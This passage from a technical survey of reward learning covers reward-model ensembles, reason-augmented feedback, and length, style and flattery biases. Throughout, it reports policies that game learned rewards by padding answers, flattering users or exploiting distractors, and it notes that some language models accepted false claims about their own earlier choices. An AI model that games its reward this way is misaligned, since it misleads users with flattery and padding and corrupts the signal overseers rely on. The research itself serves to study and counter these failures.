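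Single reward networks assigned falsely high rewards to some unvisited cells, sometimes higher than any reward in the part of the grid the agent knew. In relearning tests across 20 seeds, some new policies did substantially better than the original agent, but almost as many did substantially worse, with returns near zero.

They repeated the experiment with an ensemble of five networks, each trained on resampled comparisons. They normalised each network's output separately and used the mean as the reward. Every new policy then did at least as well as the corresponding original agent. The original agents performed about the same as before, so testing them alone would not have shown the benefit. This is probably because an original agent that enters a falsely rewarded cell produces new comparisons that correct the error, whereas a new policy trains on a frozen reward.

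The experiment suits averaging particularly well. The network receives each cell as a separate input, so training never adjusts the input weights of a cell that appears in no comparison. Its predicted reward therefore depends heavily on random starting weights, which differ between ensemble members. If the errors in 200 unvisited cells were independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each network, the largest would typically be about $2.7\sigma$ for one network and $1.2\sigma$ for the mean of five.

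An ensemble is less likely to help with Reacher's spinning arm, because every member would learn from the same slight association between velocity and reward. McKinney and colleagues used single reward models in their Half Cheetah experiments, so their results do not show whether an ensemble would have prevented the relearning failures there.

### DARL: discriminators saved during training

Ensemble members can also come from different stages of one training run. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) uses this approach to learn rewards from demonstrations. Its method, DARL, builds on GAIL, a standard imitation method that, like the method of Fu and colleagues, trains a discriminator alongside the policy. DARL derives the reward from the discriminator's output.

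As the policy improves, the discriminator trains only on increasingly good behaviour and loses its ability to recognise bad behaviour. Luo and colleagues saved discriminators throughout a GAIL run on Half Cheetah and tested them on data from policies of varying skill. Early discriminators were better at recognising poor behaviour. The final one gave poor behaviour a higher reward than good behaviour, which would mislead a new agent trained from scratch.

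DARL saves a copy of the discriminator every five iterations, giving about 100 copies over a single run of 500 iterations, and averages their rewards. The copies complement one another because each learned to judge behaviour at a different level of skill. The ensemble addresses a problem like the one McKinney and colleagues suspected on Half Cheetah, where most of the comparisons showed good running.

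A second part of the method makes the reward less dependent on the training environment's dynamics. Two small networks encode the state and the action, and training penalises encodings that help to predict the next state. The discriminator receives only these encodings, which makes it harder to learn a shaped reward, because such a reward depends on where each action leads.

Luo and colleagues tested transfer by training new policies on the frozen rewards while varying gravity between attempts. They measured how often the learned and true rewards agreed on whether a training update had improved the policy. The table compares DARL with GAIL's final discriminator and with the best of five alternatives, which include GAIL and two versions of Fu and colleagues' adversarial method.

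| Task | DARL | GAIL | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Half Cheetah | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Walker | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Policies trained on DARL's reward also earned returns close to those of policies trained on the true reward. The agreement figures are less comparable across methods than they appear, because each method's score comes from policies trained on its own reward.

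The ensemble alone did not make the reward transferable. When Luo and colleagues removed the penalty on the encodings but kept the saved discriminators on Half Cheetah, the resulting reward could train a policy under the original gravity but not under changed gravity. Saving discriminators more often, which gives a larger ensemble, generally improved results.

### Language reward models with noisy labels

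Coste and colleagues were the first to test systematically whether ensembles reduce over-optimisation in language models. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of the true reward. This model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and in half the experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They trained five smaller reward models on the same labels with different seeds, then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against each one and against the ensemble.

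The first test picked the best of up to 12,500 answers. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final true reward above that of the average single model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. These percentages depend on where the reward scale puts zero, so whether the true reward rises or falls is better evidence. With noisy labels, the true reward eventually fell when the ensemble's scores were averaged, but not when the test used the minimum score or penalised variance.

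Reinforcement learning optimised the reward models' scores more strongly. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that it performed worse.

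The conservative rules seem to have helped by limiting the policy's drift towards answers on which the members disagreed, where a few very high scores can outweigh the rest in the mean. With noisy labels, the variance between members rose to about 2.5 times its initial level when the policy optimised the mean, but only to about 1.2 times when the reward included a variance penalty.

Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and about as well as ensembles of five. Ensembling also helped with reward models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, so it added to the benefit of using larger models.

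The label errors in these experiments were random, which favours ensembles because different networks can fit the same wrong label in different ways.

### Different pretraining and shared errors

Eisenstein and colleagues used real preference data and found stronger limits. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. The resulting 25 reward models per task and size had almost the same held-out accuracy. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

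The models differed more when choosing among new answers. Two of the largest reward models picked the same best summary out of 16 in 57% of cases when they shared pretraining and 40% when they did not. Members with different pretraining therefore make less similar errors, which makes averaging them more effective under the variance formula.

The next table shows the percentage of selected answers that beat one from the original policy, according to a larger reward model. Each answer was selected as the best of 64 summaries or 32 dialogue replies, and the ensembles used the mean score of their five members.

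| Task and size of each model | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

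Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds gave the best result in every row. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the members, so it may share their errors and overstate these gains. For the largest models, Eisenstein and colleagues also used a language model not trained on this data as a judge. It again favoured ensembles over single models, but it showed more over-optimisation in reinforcement learning than the first judge did.

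A single larger model may be a better use of the same computation than an ensemble. On summaries, an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models (3.85 billion parameters in total) scored 85.0%, against 85.3% for a single 3-billion-parameter model. On dialogue, the ensemble was slightly ahead, with 79.2% against 77.9%. An ensemble of five of the smallest models did worse than a single 770-million-parameter model on both tasks, although it took more computation to run.

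The combination rule mattered little. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the conservative rules did slightly better only with smaller models on summaries. This differs from what Coste and colleagues found, perhaps because choosing among 64 answers gives a policy fewer chances to exploit one member's errors than choosing among 12,500.

In reinforcement learning, even varied ensembles failed when their members were weak. On summarisation, with the smallest reward models and the weakest KL penalty, the judge's score was −1.78 for a single model, −1.31 for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and −0.82 for one with different pretraining seeds. Making the KL penalty ten times stronger raised all three scores to about −0.4, so the stronger penalty improved on the single model more than either ensemble did.

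Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for errors common to all members. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies contained a list. After training on the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies contained one, and the same happened when training on three of the five members individually. Policies trained to summarise well produced summaries that were twice as long as before and copied longer passages from the source. Policies trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, so there were fewer details to get wrong.

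The lists were equally common in preferred and rejected replies, so the members could not have learned to reward them from a simple difference in frequency. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way and their agreement makes an unfamiliar answer look safe. They expect dropout, which approximates an ensemble with less compute, to have the same weakness.

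### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running five large reward models for every answer is expensive. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by averaging the members' weights, which produces a single network:

1. Start all members from the same pretrained language model.
2. Fine-tune each one with a different data order and slightly different settings, such as the learning rate. The members can also start from different checkpoints of an earlier fine-tuning run.
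3. Average each weight across the members, and use the resulting network as the reward model.

Averaging the weights of reward models works when they are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, because their weights remain close enough that the points between them also give accurate models. Averaging the weights of two arbitrary neural networks usually produces a useless network.

Ramé and colleagues argue that weight averaging suppresses rare features more strongly than score averaging does. In a simplified model with two layers, let $p_j$ be the share of training runs that learn feature $j$. With many members, the feature's strength is proportional to $p_j$ under score averaging and to $p_j^2$ under weight averaging, because the feature depends on both layers. A feature learned in 20% of runs therefore keeps 20% of its strength under score averaging but only 4% under weight averaging.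 A feature learned in every run keeps all of its strength under both.

They tested weight averaging on the Reddit summaries, using labels from a large language model. When they flipped 25% of the training labels, weight averaging reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than score averaging and was slightly more accurate on summaries from new sources. In reinforcement learning, a policy trained with the weight average of six reward models beat one trained with the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by the language model that had supplied the labels.

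To save computing resources, Ramé and colleagues tested ordinary ensembles, which average models' scores, with only two models. Averaging the weights of two models worked better, but there were no larger ensembles to compare with the results for averaging the weights of six or ten. Averaging the weights of ten models instead of six delayed the fall in reward but did not raise its peak, perhaps because the additional four models were less accurate.

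Weight averaging does not remove distractors that all members share. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies on summary length, the averaged model probably will too. The method also cannot combine members from different pretraining runs, which were the best source of variety in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Because it produces a single model, disagreement between members can no longer serve as a warning. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) found that networks similar enough for weight averaging tended to make the same errors more often than networks that training had led to separate solutions.

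### Cheaper ensembles and their costs

Recent methods save computation by having the ensemble members share most of one network. The simplest method trains several small output networks, called heads, on top of one language model. *AERO* (2026), a method that uses disagreement to decide when to consult a larger reward model, has 20 heads with two hidden layers of 128 units each, all on one pretrained encoder. The encoder processes each answer only once. But if it discards information about the answer, none of the heads can recover it.

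Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, allows more variation. It freezes the pretrained weights and adds a small trainable correction to each of many weight matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% of the original 16.8 million. Five members therefore add about 4%. *Soft Specialists* (2026) explains that the members can share one copy of the frozen model and score answers in parallel. This saves memory, but each member must still do most of its own computation because its corrections change the values passed to later layers.

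The table compares ensembles of $K$ members with a single fine-tuned reward model of the same size, whose memory and computation count as 1.

| Type of ensemble | Training | Memory for scoring | Computation for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different pretraining seeds | $K$ pretraining runs and $K$ fine-tuning runs | $K$ | $K$ |
| Different fine-tuning seeds | $K$ fine-tuning runs | $K$ | $K$ |
| Averaged weights | $K$ fine-tuning runs | 1 | 1 |
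| LoRA | $K$ sets of small corrections | Slightly more than 1 | About $K$ |
| Separate heads | $K$ small heads | Slightly more than 1 | Slightly more than 1 |

*UMM-RM* (2025) reports that, in earlier work, LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. Its own method, which is similar to weight averaging, divides a reward model into several specialised parts during training and then merges them into one model.

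*RewardUQ* compared separate heads, LoRA, dropout and a Bayesian method on language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though it tested LoRA and dropout only up to 4 billion. It scored each method on whether its confident predictions were correct, and no method was consistently best. The size and prior training of the underlying language model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that leave this model unchanged, such as separate heads, did much better when it had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. When it was an ordinary language model, they did worse than LoRA and dropout. *RewardUQ* did not train any policies, so it does not show which method best resists exploitation.

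### More varied members

Using different model architectures may add more variety to an ensemble than changing seeds. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) reports that, among 261 models that predict brain activity, different architectures contributed most of the useful variety, while different seeds and training-data subsets contributed little. A selected 15 of the models came within 0.0018 of the full ensemble's score of about 0.35, using one seventeenth of the compute. Brain prediction is a different task from reward modelling, but the result agrees with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning seeds give limited variety.

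Even different models can share errors. Afrin and Shihab cite studies from 2025 that found correlated failures across large families of language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) first rewarded a language model according to its own judgement of its solutions to school mathematics problems, then replaced this judgement with those of several models. The reward became smoother, but the share of correct answers still collapsed late in training while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The policy had apparently found solutions that all the evaluators overrated.

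The experiment could detect this collapse because mathematics problems have known answers. For open-ended tasks, researchers often use a stronger reward model as the reference, and its errors distort the measurement. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in the reference looks exactly like an error shared by all ensemble members. They propose using two references with unrelated errors, such as an exact automatic check and a separate language model.

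## Feedback that tells the learner which feature mattered

When two features always vary together in the training comparisons, more comparisons of the same kind cannot show which one the person cares about. The learner needs a different kind of information, such as a reason for the choice, a list of relevant features, or a comparison in which the two features vary separately. All three have made learned rewards more robust in mostly simulated experiments. They also require more from people, and a wrong or incomplete reason can make the model ignore something that matters.

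### Why a bare comparison is not enough

In the earlier example, a robot chooses between boxes, and the training comparisons always prefer a large red box to a small blue one. If a linear reward model gives weight $w_s$ to being large and $w_c$ to being red, the predicted score difference is $w_s + w_c$ in every comparison. Weights of (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) therefore give the same loss.

When a large blue box is compared with a small red one, the difference is $w_s - w_c$. The three models predict 4, 0 and −4, so a single answer is strong evidence against at least one of them. A person who says "because it is larger" gives similar information without seeing the second pair, if the learner can connect the sentence to the right feature.

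### ReCouPLe

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* describes a method from March 2026, called ReCouPLe, that learns from comparisons with short written reasons. It works as follows:

1. A frozen language model turns the reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a vector $\psi$, and the task description into a vector $\theta$.
2. A trainable network turns each trajectory $\tau$ into a vector $\phi(\tau)$ of the same length. The reward is the inner product $\phi(\tau)^\top\theta$.
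3. The method splits the trajectory vector into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:
$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel .$$
4. The reward splits in the same way, into $r_\parallel = \phi_\parallel^\top\theta$ and $r_\perp = \phi_\perp^\top\theta$.

Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to $r_\parallel$ alone, so the part of the reward along the reason has to explain the preference. A second loss restricts the other part, $r_\perp$. In ReCouPLe-EC, this loss is the squared difference between the two trajectories' values of $r_\perp$, which pushes them to be equal. ReCouPLe-IC only encourages the difference in $r_\parallel$ to exceed the difference in $r_\perp$, and adds the ordinary loss on the total reward. A third loss keeps $r_\parallel$ below a set share of the reward's total magnitude, so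 the network does not put the whole reward into it.

For example, let $\psi = (1, 0)$ and $\theta = (1, 1)$. Suppose the network represents the preferred trajectory as (1, 4) and the other as (1, 0), where the second coordinate encodes colour. The total rewards are 5 and 1, and the ordinary loss is only 0.02. But $r_\parallel$ is 1 for both trajectories, so the loss on the reason is 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. The penalty on $r_\perp$ is $4^2 = 16$. To reduce both terms, training has to move the preference into the first coordinate.

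These losses alone do not keep colour out of the first coordinate. The trajectory network has to learn what the direction $\psi$ stands for, and if the larger cube were red in every task, the network could satisfy all three losses by using $\psi$ to represent redness. ReCouPLe's experiments avoid this by training on several tasks that share a reason but pair size with different colours. A rule based on size works in all of these tasks, but one based on colour would have to reverse between them. The paper attributes its results to this sharing, but it reports no version of ReCouPLe trained on a single task, so it does not show that a reason would be enough where the colours never vary.

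### The colour-swap test

The main test uses ManiSkill, a robot simulator. Each scene contains a red and a blue cube of different sizes, and the robot should handle the larger one. In training, the larger cube is always red in the Pick and Pull tasks and always blue in Place and Push. Each task has 1,000 comparisons between a trajectory that handles the larger cube and one that handles the smaller. The test then swaps the colours.

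The table gives the multi-task models' accuracy on held-out comparisons after training on Pick and Place. Chance is 0.5, and each figure is the average of three runs. "Reason as extra loss" adds a second Bradley–Terry loss on the score along the reason but does not restrict the rest of the reward.

| Model | Pick, original | Pick, swapped | Place, original | Place, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
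| Single task, no reasons | 0.980 | 0.540 | 1.000 | 0.830 |
| Both tasks, no reasons | 0.953 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.820 |
| Reason as extra loss | 0.940 | 0.620 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 0.967 | 0.633 | 1.000 | 0.807 |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 0.993 | 0.820 | 1.000 | 0.940 |

Only the strict version helped much, apparently because it restricts $r_\perp$. In an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, dropping this restriction lowered average accuracy after the swap from 0.872 to 0.726, close to the 0.71 of the two-task model that received no reasons. Also removing the limit on the share of $r_\parallel$ made no further difference. Most of the benefit therefore came from preventing other features from explaining the preference, and rewarding the named feature added little on its own.

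With all four tasks, the advantage nearly disappeared. Average accuracy after the swap was 0.878 for ReCouPLe-EC and 0.864 for the model without reasons, which did better on Pull. The varied pairings of colour and size across tasks apparently provided much of the information that had previously come from the reasons.

Reasons helped far more when the reward model worked from images. After the swap, a single-task model's accuracy was 0.167 on Pick and 0.053 on Pull, so it was mostly following colour. With four tasks, average accuracy was 0.705 without reasons, 0.889 when the reason was added as an extra loss, and 0.985 with ReCouPLe-EC. In the two-task version, ReCouPLe-EC reached only 0.707 on Pick.

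The learner doesn't need a reason for every comparison. With reasons for only 25% of them, ReCouPLe-EC scored 0.783 on Pick and 0.940 on Place after the swap. This was an easy test of sparse reasons because every missing reason would have been the same sentence. Replacing that sentence with 16 paraphrases per task raised accuracy slightly, to 0.867 and 0.967.

Tests in Meta-World, another simulator, used several reasons. In one, the background colour matched the preference during training, and the match was then reversed. Accuracy on a pushing task was 0.233 for a single-task model without reasons, 0.713 for ReCouPLe-EC and 0.793 for ReCouPLe-IC. ReCouPLe-IC, the looser version, probably did better because the strict version penalises differences between trajectories that the stated reason leaves out, and some of those differences mattered. On a new task with no comparisons of its own, the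 two versions scored 0.663 and 0.627, against 0.547 without reasons, so only a modest part of the benefit carried over.

Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also succeeded more often than those trained on the alternatives. However, all these policies learned from recorded trajectories, which gave them less opportunity to find exploits than the million steps of trial and error that produced the spinning arm. All the experiments took place in simulation, and a program generated every label and reason. In Meta-World, the program sampled reasons according to how much each component of the true reward favoured the preferred trajectory, and a person may not be able to judge this as well.

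### Lists of relevant features

A person can give an instruction instead of explaining each choice, and a language model can infer from it which inputs are relevant. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) did this for a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. GPT-4o read each instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and marked each of the 19 numbers in the state as relevant or irrelevant. The reward model then learned from demonstrations.

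The simplest way to use the list is to set the irrelevant inputs to zero. Hwang and colleagues instead add random noise to one irrelevant input at a time and penalise any change in the reward. Their noise is uniform between 0 and 1, so in a linear model the average penalty on input $j$ is $|w_j|/2$. This is an L1 penalty on the listed distractors alone, so in the spin example it could remove the weight on spin without shrinking the weight on closeness.

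The softer penalty also works when the list contains mistakes. When an instruction was clear, GPT-4o found all the relevant inputs, but 21% of the inputs it marked as relevant were irrelevant. When the instruction was incomplete, as in "Stay away", it missed 9% of the relevant inputs, and 47% of the inputs it marked were irrelevant. Deleting inputs worked well with correct lists but poorly with GPT-4o's, while the softer penalty was effective with both. A model that used the instruction only as an extra input needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match the softer penalty.

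Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. Regret was 45% lower with GPT-4o's lists than with the instruction as an extra input, and 59% lower with correct lists. Regret here compared the best recorded trajectory with the one the learned reward ranked highest, so it did not test a newly trained policy.

### Questions about individual features

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people about features directly. In their main task, people compare mushrooms that differ in six features, including colour, shape and smell. A person picks the better mushroom, then says which colour is better, which shape is better, and so on. The person also describes which features mattered.

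The method treats any feature the person does not name as irrelevant to that comparison. It swaps the two mushrooms' values on that feature, keeps the label, and adds the result to the training data. If the person names one of six features, the other five can be swapped in $2^5 - 1 = 31$ combinations, so one answer produces up to 31 extra comparisons.

In the box example, this turns "large red beats small blue" into "large blue beats small red". The loss on the two comparisons together is

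$$-\ln\sigma(w_s + w_c) - \ln\sigma(w_s - w_c), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

It has the same value for $w_c$ and $-w_c$, and for any given $w_s$ it is lowest at $w_c = 0$. The extra comparison therefore removes the weight on colour.

The model learns to ignore colour even if the person cares a little about it. Suppose the true weights are 2 for size and 1 for colour, and the person mentions only size. The new label is correct, since a large blue box scores 2 and a small red one scores 1, but the model can't choose between a large red box and a large blue one.

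In simulations, combining the feature questions with swapping learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than either did alone, and the advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. The combination also beat plain comparisons on a flight-booking task that used real people's descriptions, which GPT-4 converted into lists of features. The method assumes that the reward is a sum of separate contributions from known features, so it would work poorly on tasks like the itch-scratching one, where each input matters only in combination with others. Swapping one feature is also harder in text, where changing an answer's tone may change its content.

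### Asking about hypothetical behaviour

A learner can also design situations that separate the possible explanations. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a train towards fewer people. If one track is always empty in the training data, a rule that minimises deaths and a rule against actively causing harm lead to the same action, so the learner can only tell them apart using a case with people on both tracks.

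Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of the environment that can generate trajectories. It then searches for trajectories that serve one of four aims:

- **Uncertainty:** an ensemble of reward models disagrees most about them.
- **High reward:** the current model scores them highest, which can expose exploits.
- **Low reward:** the current model scores them lowest, which can expose dangerous states.
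- **Novelty:** they differ most from the trajectories that already have labels.

The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward model trains on those labels. An adjustable term in the search favours realistic trajectories.

In a navigation test, the agent started near the goal during training but near a trap during testing. Reward models trained on ordinary behaviour in the training environment had no examples of the trap, and their agents fell into it 75% of the time. With ReQueST, the reward model detected every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap.

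The same test included an error similar to the signed distance in the feeding task. Moving up and to the right led to the goal, so the early reward model predicted even higher reward for continuing past it. The high-reward queries went to the upper-right corner, where the simulated user labelled them neutral. A reason such as "it is closer to the goal" would not have corrected this error, because moving up and to the right also reduces the distance to the goal until the goal is reached.

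When test conditions matched training, ReQueST did no better than ordinary queries in navigation and digit recognition, and sometimes did worse. Its success in navigation also relied on a built-in model of movement and on queries that could place the agent anywhere. In a car-racing game, ReQueST beat ordinary queries even though training and test conditions were the same. The ordinary queries were less varied and rarely showed the car leaving the road. Unrestricted queries were hard to understand in this game, and realistic ones worked best. For the spinning arm, the learned model of the environment would have to represent speeds far beyond those in its training data.

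### Repeated querying on the spinning arm

Collecting comparisons of the current policy's behaviour, which seems a simpler way to find such cases, did not fix the policy in an experiment by Tien and colleagues. They first trained a reward model and a policy in the usual way. In each round after that, they used the true reward to compare ten trajectories from the latest policy with one another and with the original trajectories, added these comparisons to the dataset and continued training both networks. After 50 rounds, test error was still very low and the policy still performed poorly.

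This is surprising, because a policy that exploits the reward produces the comparison missing from the original data. In the linear spin example, an arm spinning at 100 scores 5 and a motionless arm at the target scores 1. A label in favour of the motionless arm adds 4.02 to the loss, so training should soon reduce the weight on spin.

A neural network can make a narrower correction, such as penalising a spin speed of 100 while still rewarding a speed of 50. The policy may instead find another distractor to exploit. Each new comparison records that the trajectory was worse but not why, so the network may also attribute the difference to the wrong feature.

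Details of the procedure may also have affected the result. With 324 original trajectories, ten new ones would add 3,285 comparisons, about 6% of the original 52,326, so the old data would dominate the early rounds. Each round also started from the previous round's policy, which may have been stuck in poor behaviour. Tien and colleagues presented the experiment as preliminary and did not test these explanations. Christiano and colleagues succeeded with queries throughout training on other simulated robots, which suggests that the result does not apply to repeated querying in general.

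### What the feedback costs people

A person can compare two short clips in a few seconds. Peng and colleagues tested how much more effort it takes to answer more detailed questions, using 36 people who answered 30 questions each. Participants who answered questions about every feature took longer and reported more difficulty than those who only made comparisons. Participants who made comparisons and also described what mattered did not take significantly longer or report significantly more frustration.

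That second result is odd, since this group had the most to do. With only 12 people per group, differences between individuals could have hidden a real burden. The participants were also given a reward function to work from, which is easier than explaining their own preferences.

Hypothetical queries require a model of the environment, which can take more work to build than the labels take to collect. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with human contractors on an apple-collecting task in a simulated 3D arena. The contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to train that model, and only 10 hours drawing curves to show how good each moment of a clip was. The agent collected two of three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than a standard method. The environment model could be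 reused for later tasks, which would spread the hours of exploration across them.

Some useful feedback can be collected without asking people more questions. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić recorded which sounds, videos and head movements 25 people chose to try while customising a robot. A network learned features that separate the options people tried from those they ignored. With 42 other people, these features captured preferences better than features learned without human input. But people can try an option for reasons unrelated to what they finally want, so this method may also pick up distractors.

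### When the reason is wrong

People can give confident reasons for choices they did not make. In an *Aligning to Illusions* experiment, 50 people chose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They did not notice the swap in 91% of these cases, and some of their explanations praised details found only in the rejected answer. Because the experiment deliberately deceived people, the 91% figure does not estimate how often ordinary reasons are wrong.

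The paper recounts an older experiment by Nisbett and Wilson that is closer to the problem of distractors. Shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position, and they explained their choices by citing nonexistent differences between the pairs.

With such answers, a method like ReCouPLe would train the reward model to attribute choices caused by position to a quality like softness. This might do little harm if position varied at random, since the errors would mostly add noise. But if people chose longer responses and said they were "more informative", the network could learn to treat length, a distractor, as informativeness and reward it. ReCouPLe's tests varied the wording and number of reasons but did not measure the effect of wrong ones.

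Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators' choices may themselves be unreliable, because people often form an opinion only when asked for one. In their data on harmful content, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. When annotators form an opinion on the spot, the reason they give for it may reveal little about what they would want later.

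The problem remains when language models supply the choices and reasons. *Aligning to Illusions* tested 15 models by telling them that they had chosen the opposite answer, and six accepted this in 4% to 33% of cases.

Peng and colleagues' method assumes that someone who mentions only size would still prefer the large box if the colours were swapped. A designer could test this assumption by showing the person some of these swapped pairs. If the answer changes, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete, and the new label is evidence about which feature mattered.

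## Length, style and flattery as distractors in language reward models

A language reward model assigns a single score to an answer given its prompt. Human raters disproportionately prefer answers that are longer, neatly formatted or agreeable to the user, so the model learns to score these features directly. A policy can then increase its reward by padding its answers and flattering the user. Correcting this requires deciding when such a feature is irrelevant, which depends on the prompt.

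The condition for a distractor, $r(x,z)=r(x,z')$, holds for length on some prompts and fails on others. A second paragraph adds nothing for someone who asks for the capital of Australia, but it may add a great deal for someone who asks how vaccines work. The value of style and agreement also varies, since a numbered list suits a recipe but not a letter of condolence, and agreement is right when the user is right. A reward model that ignored length everywhere would therefore misjudge some answers. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that adding words without adding content should not raise the score, unless the prompt asks for more words.

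### Early measurements of length bias

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) measured length bias on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to open-ended questions, Stack contains upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model deliberately wrote a good and a bad reply. Lengths in the table are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Dataset | Comparisons won by the longer answer | Reward model accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Answer length before and after reinforcement learning | Share of reward gain not due to length |
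|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 100 / 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 203 / 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 59 / 94 | 27% |

The last column comes from grouping answers into bands of 20 tokens and measuring how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers. The WebGPT labels favour length only slightly, but as with the spinning arm, a slight bias in the data became the policy's main source of reward.

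The paper then replaced the learned reward with a formula that depends only on length and is highest at a chosen target. Policies trained on it beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models, which may favour length, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer outputs, which won only 48% and 52% of comparisons.

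Subtracting a length penalty from the reward did not reliably work. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward did not rise during training. On RLCD, the answers got shorter but lost to the ordinary policy's answers more often than they won.

More recent work treats length as one of many shortcuts. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2025) groups it with an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *HARVE* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs, each with a good answer and one that exploits a known weakness. The pairs cover 13 kinds of exploit, and all eight reward models tested failed severely on some of them.

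The direction of the length bias can also change with the task. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* found that ordinary reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer solutions to mathematics problems. A fixed penalty on length would make that error worse.

### Rewriting an answer to test the score

The text counterpart of a transfer test changes one feature of an answer, keeps the content, and checks whether the score changes. Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" and the reward model gives 1.2 to the answer "About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." A language model then rewrites the answer as five sentences with the same facts, and the score rises to 2.0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the padded version now has a 69% chance of being preferred to the original.

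Length may not explain the whole gap, because the rewriter may also have changed the tone or the choice of words. A method called RATE (Reber and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by rewriting twice. The rewriter then shortens the long version, and the result scores 1.5. The long and shortened versions both carry the rewriter's style, so the difference of 0.5 between their scores is a better estimate of the effect of length. The remaining 0.3 of the gap comes from the rewriting itself.

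Flattery can be tested in the same way by adding praise for the user. Agreement is harder to test because an answer that agrees with a false claim has different content. Instead, one can keep the answer fixed and change the prompt. If the user says "I think it's ten minutes" in one version and "I think it's three" in the other, the answer "ten minutes" is equally correct in both.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the double rewrite to answers from a helpfulness dataset. A model unaffected by length would score the shorter version higher about half the time, but an ordinary reward model with 9 billion parameters did so in 24.6% of cases. When comparing a long answer that stayed on topic with a long one that drifted, it chose correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. The sample was small, drawn from a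 set of 300 comparisons across three subjects.

These tests detect only the features that someone thought to change. They also use text produced by a rewriter, and a policy optimised against the reward model may produce stranger text.

### A separate score for length

An ensemble does not remove a feature that all its members reward, so the remedies change the training data or the structure of the model. ODIN, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024, gives the reward model two output layers, one for quality ($r_q$) and one for length ($r_\ell$). In outline, its loss is

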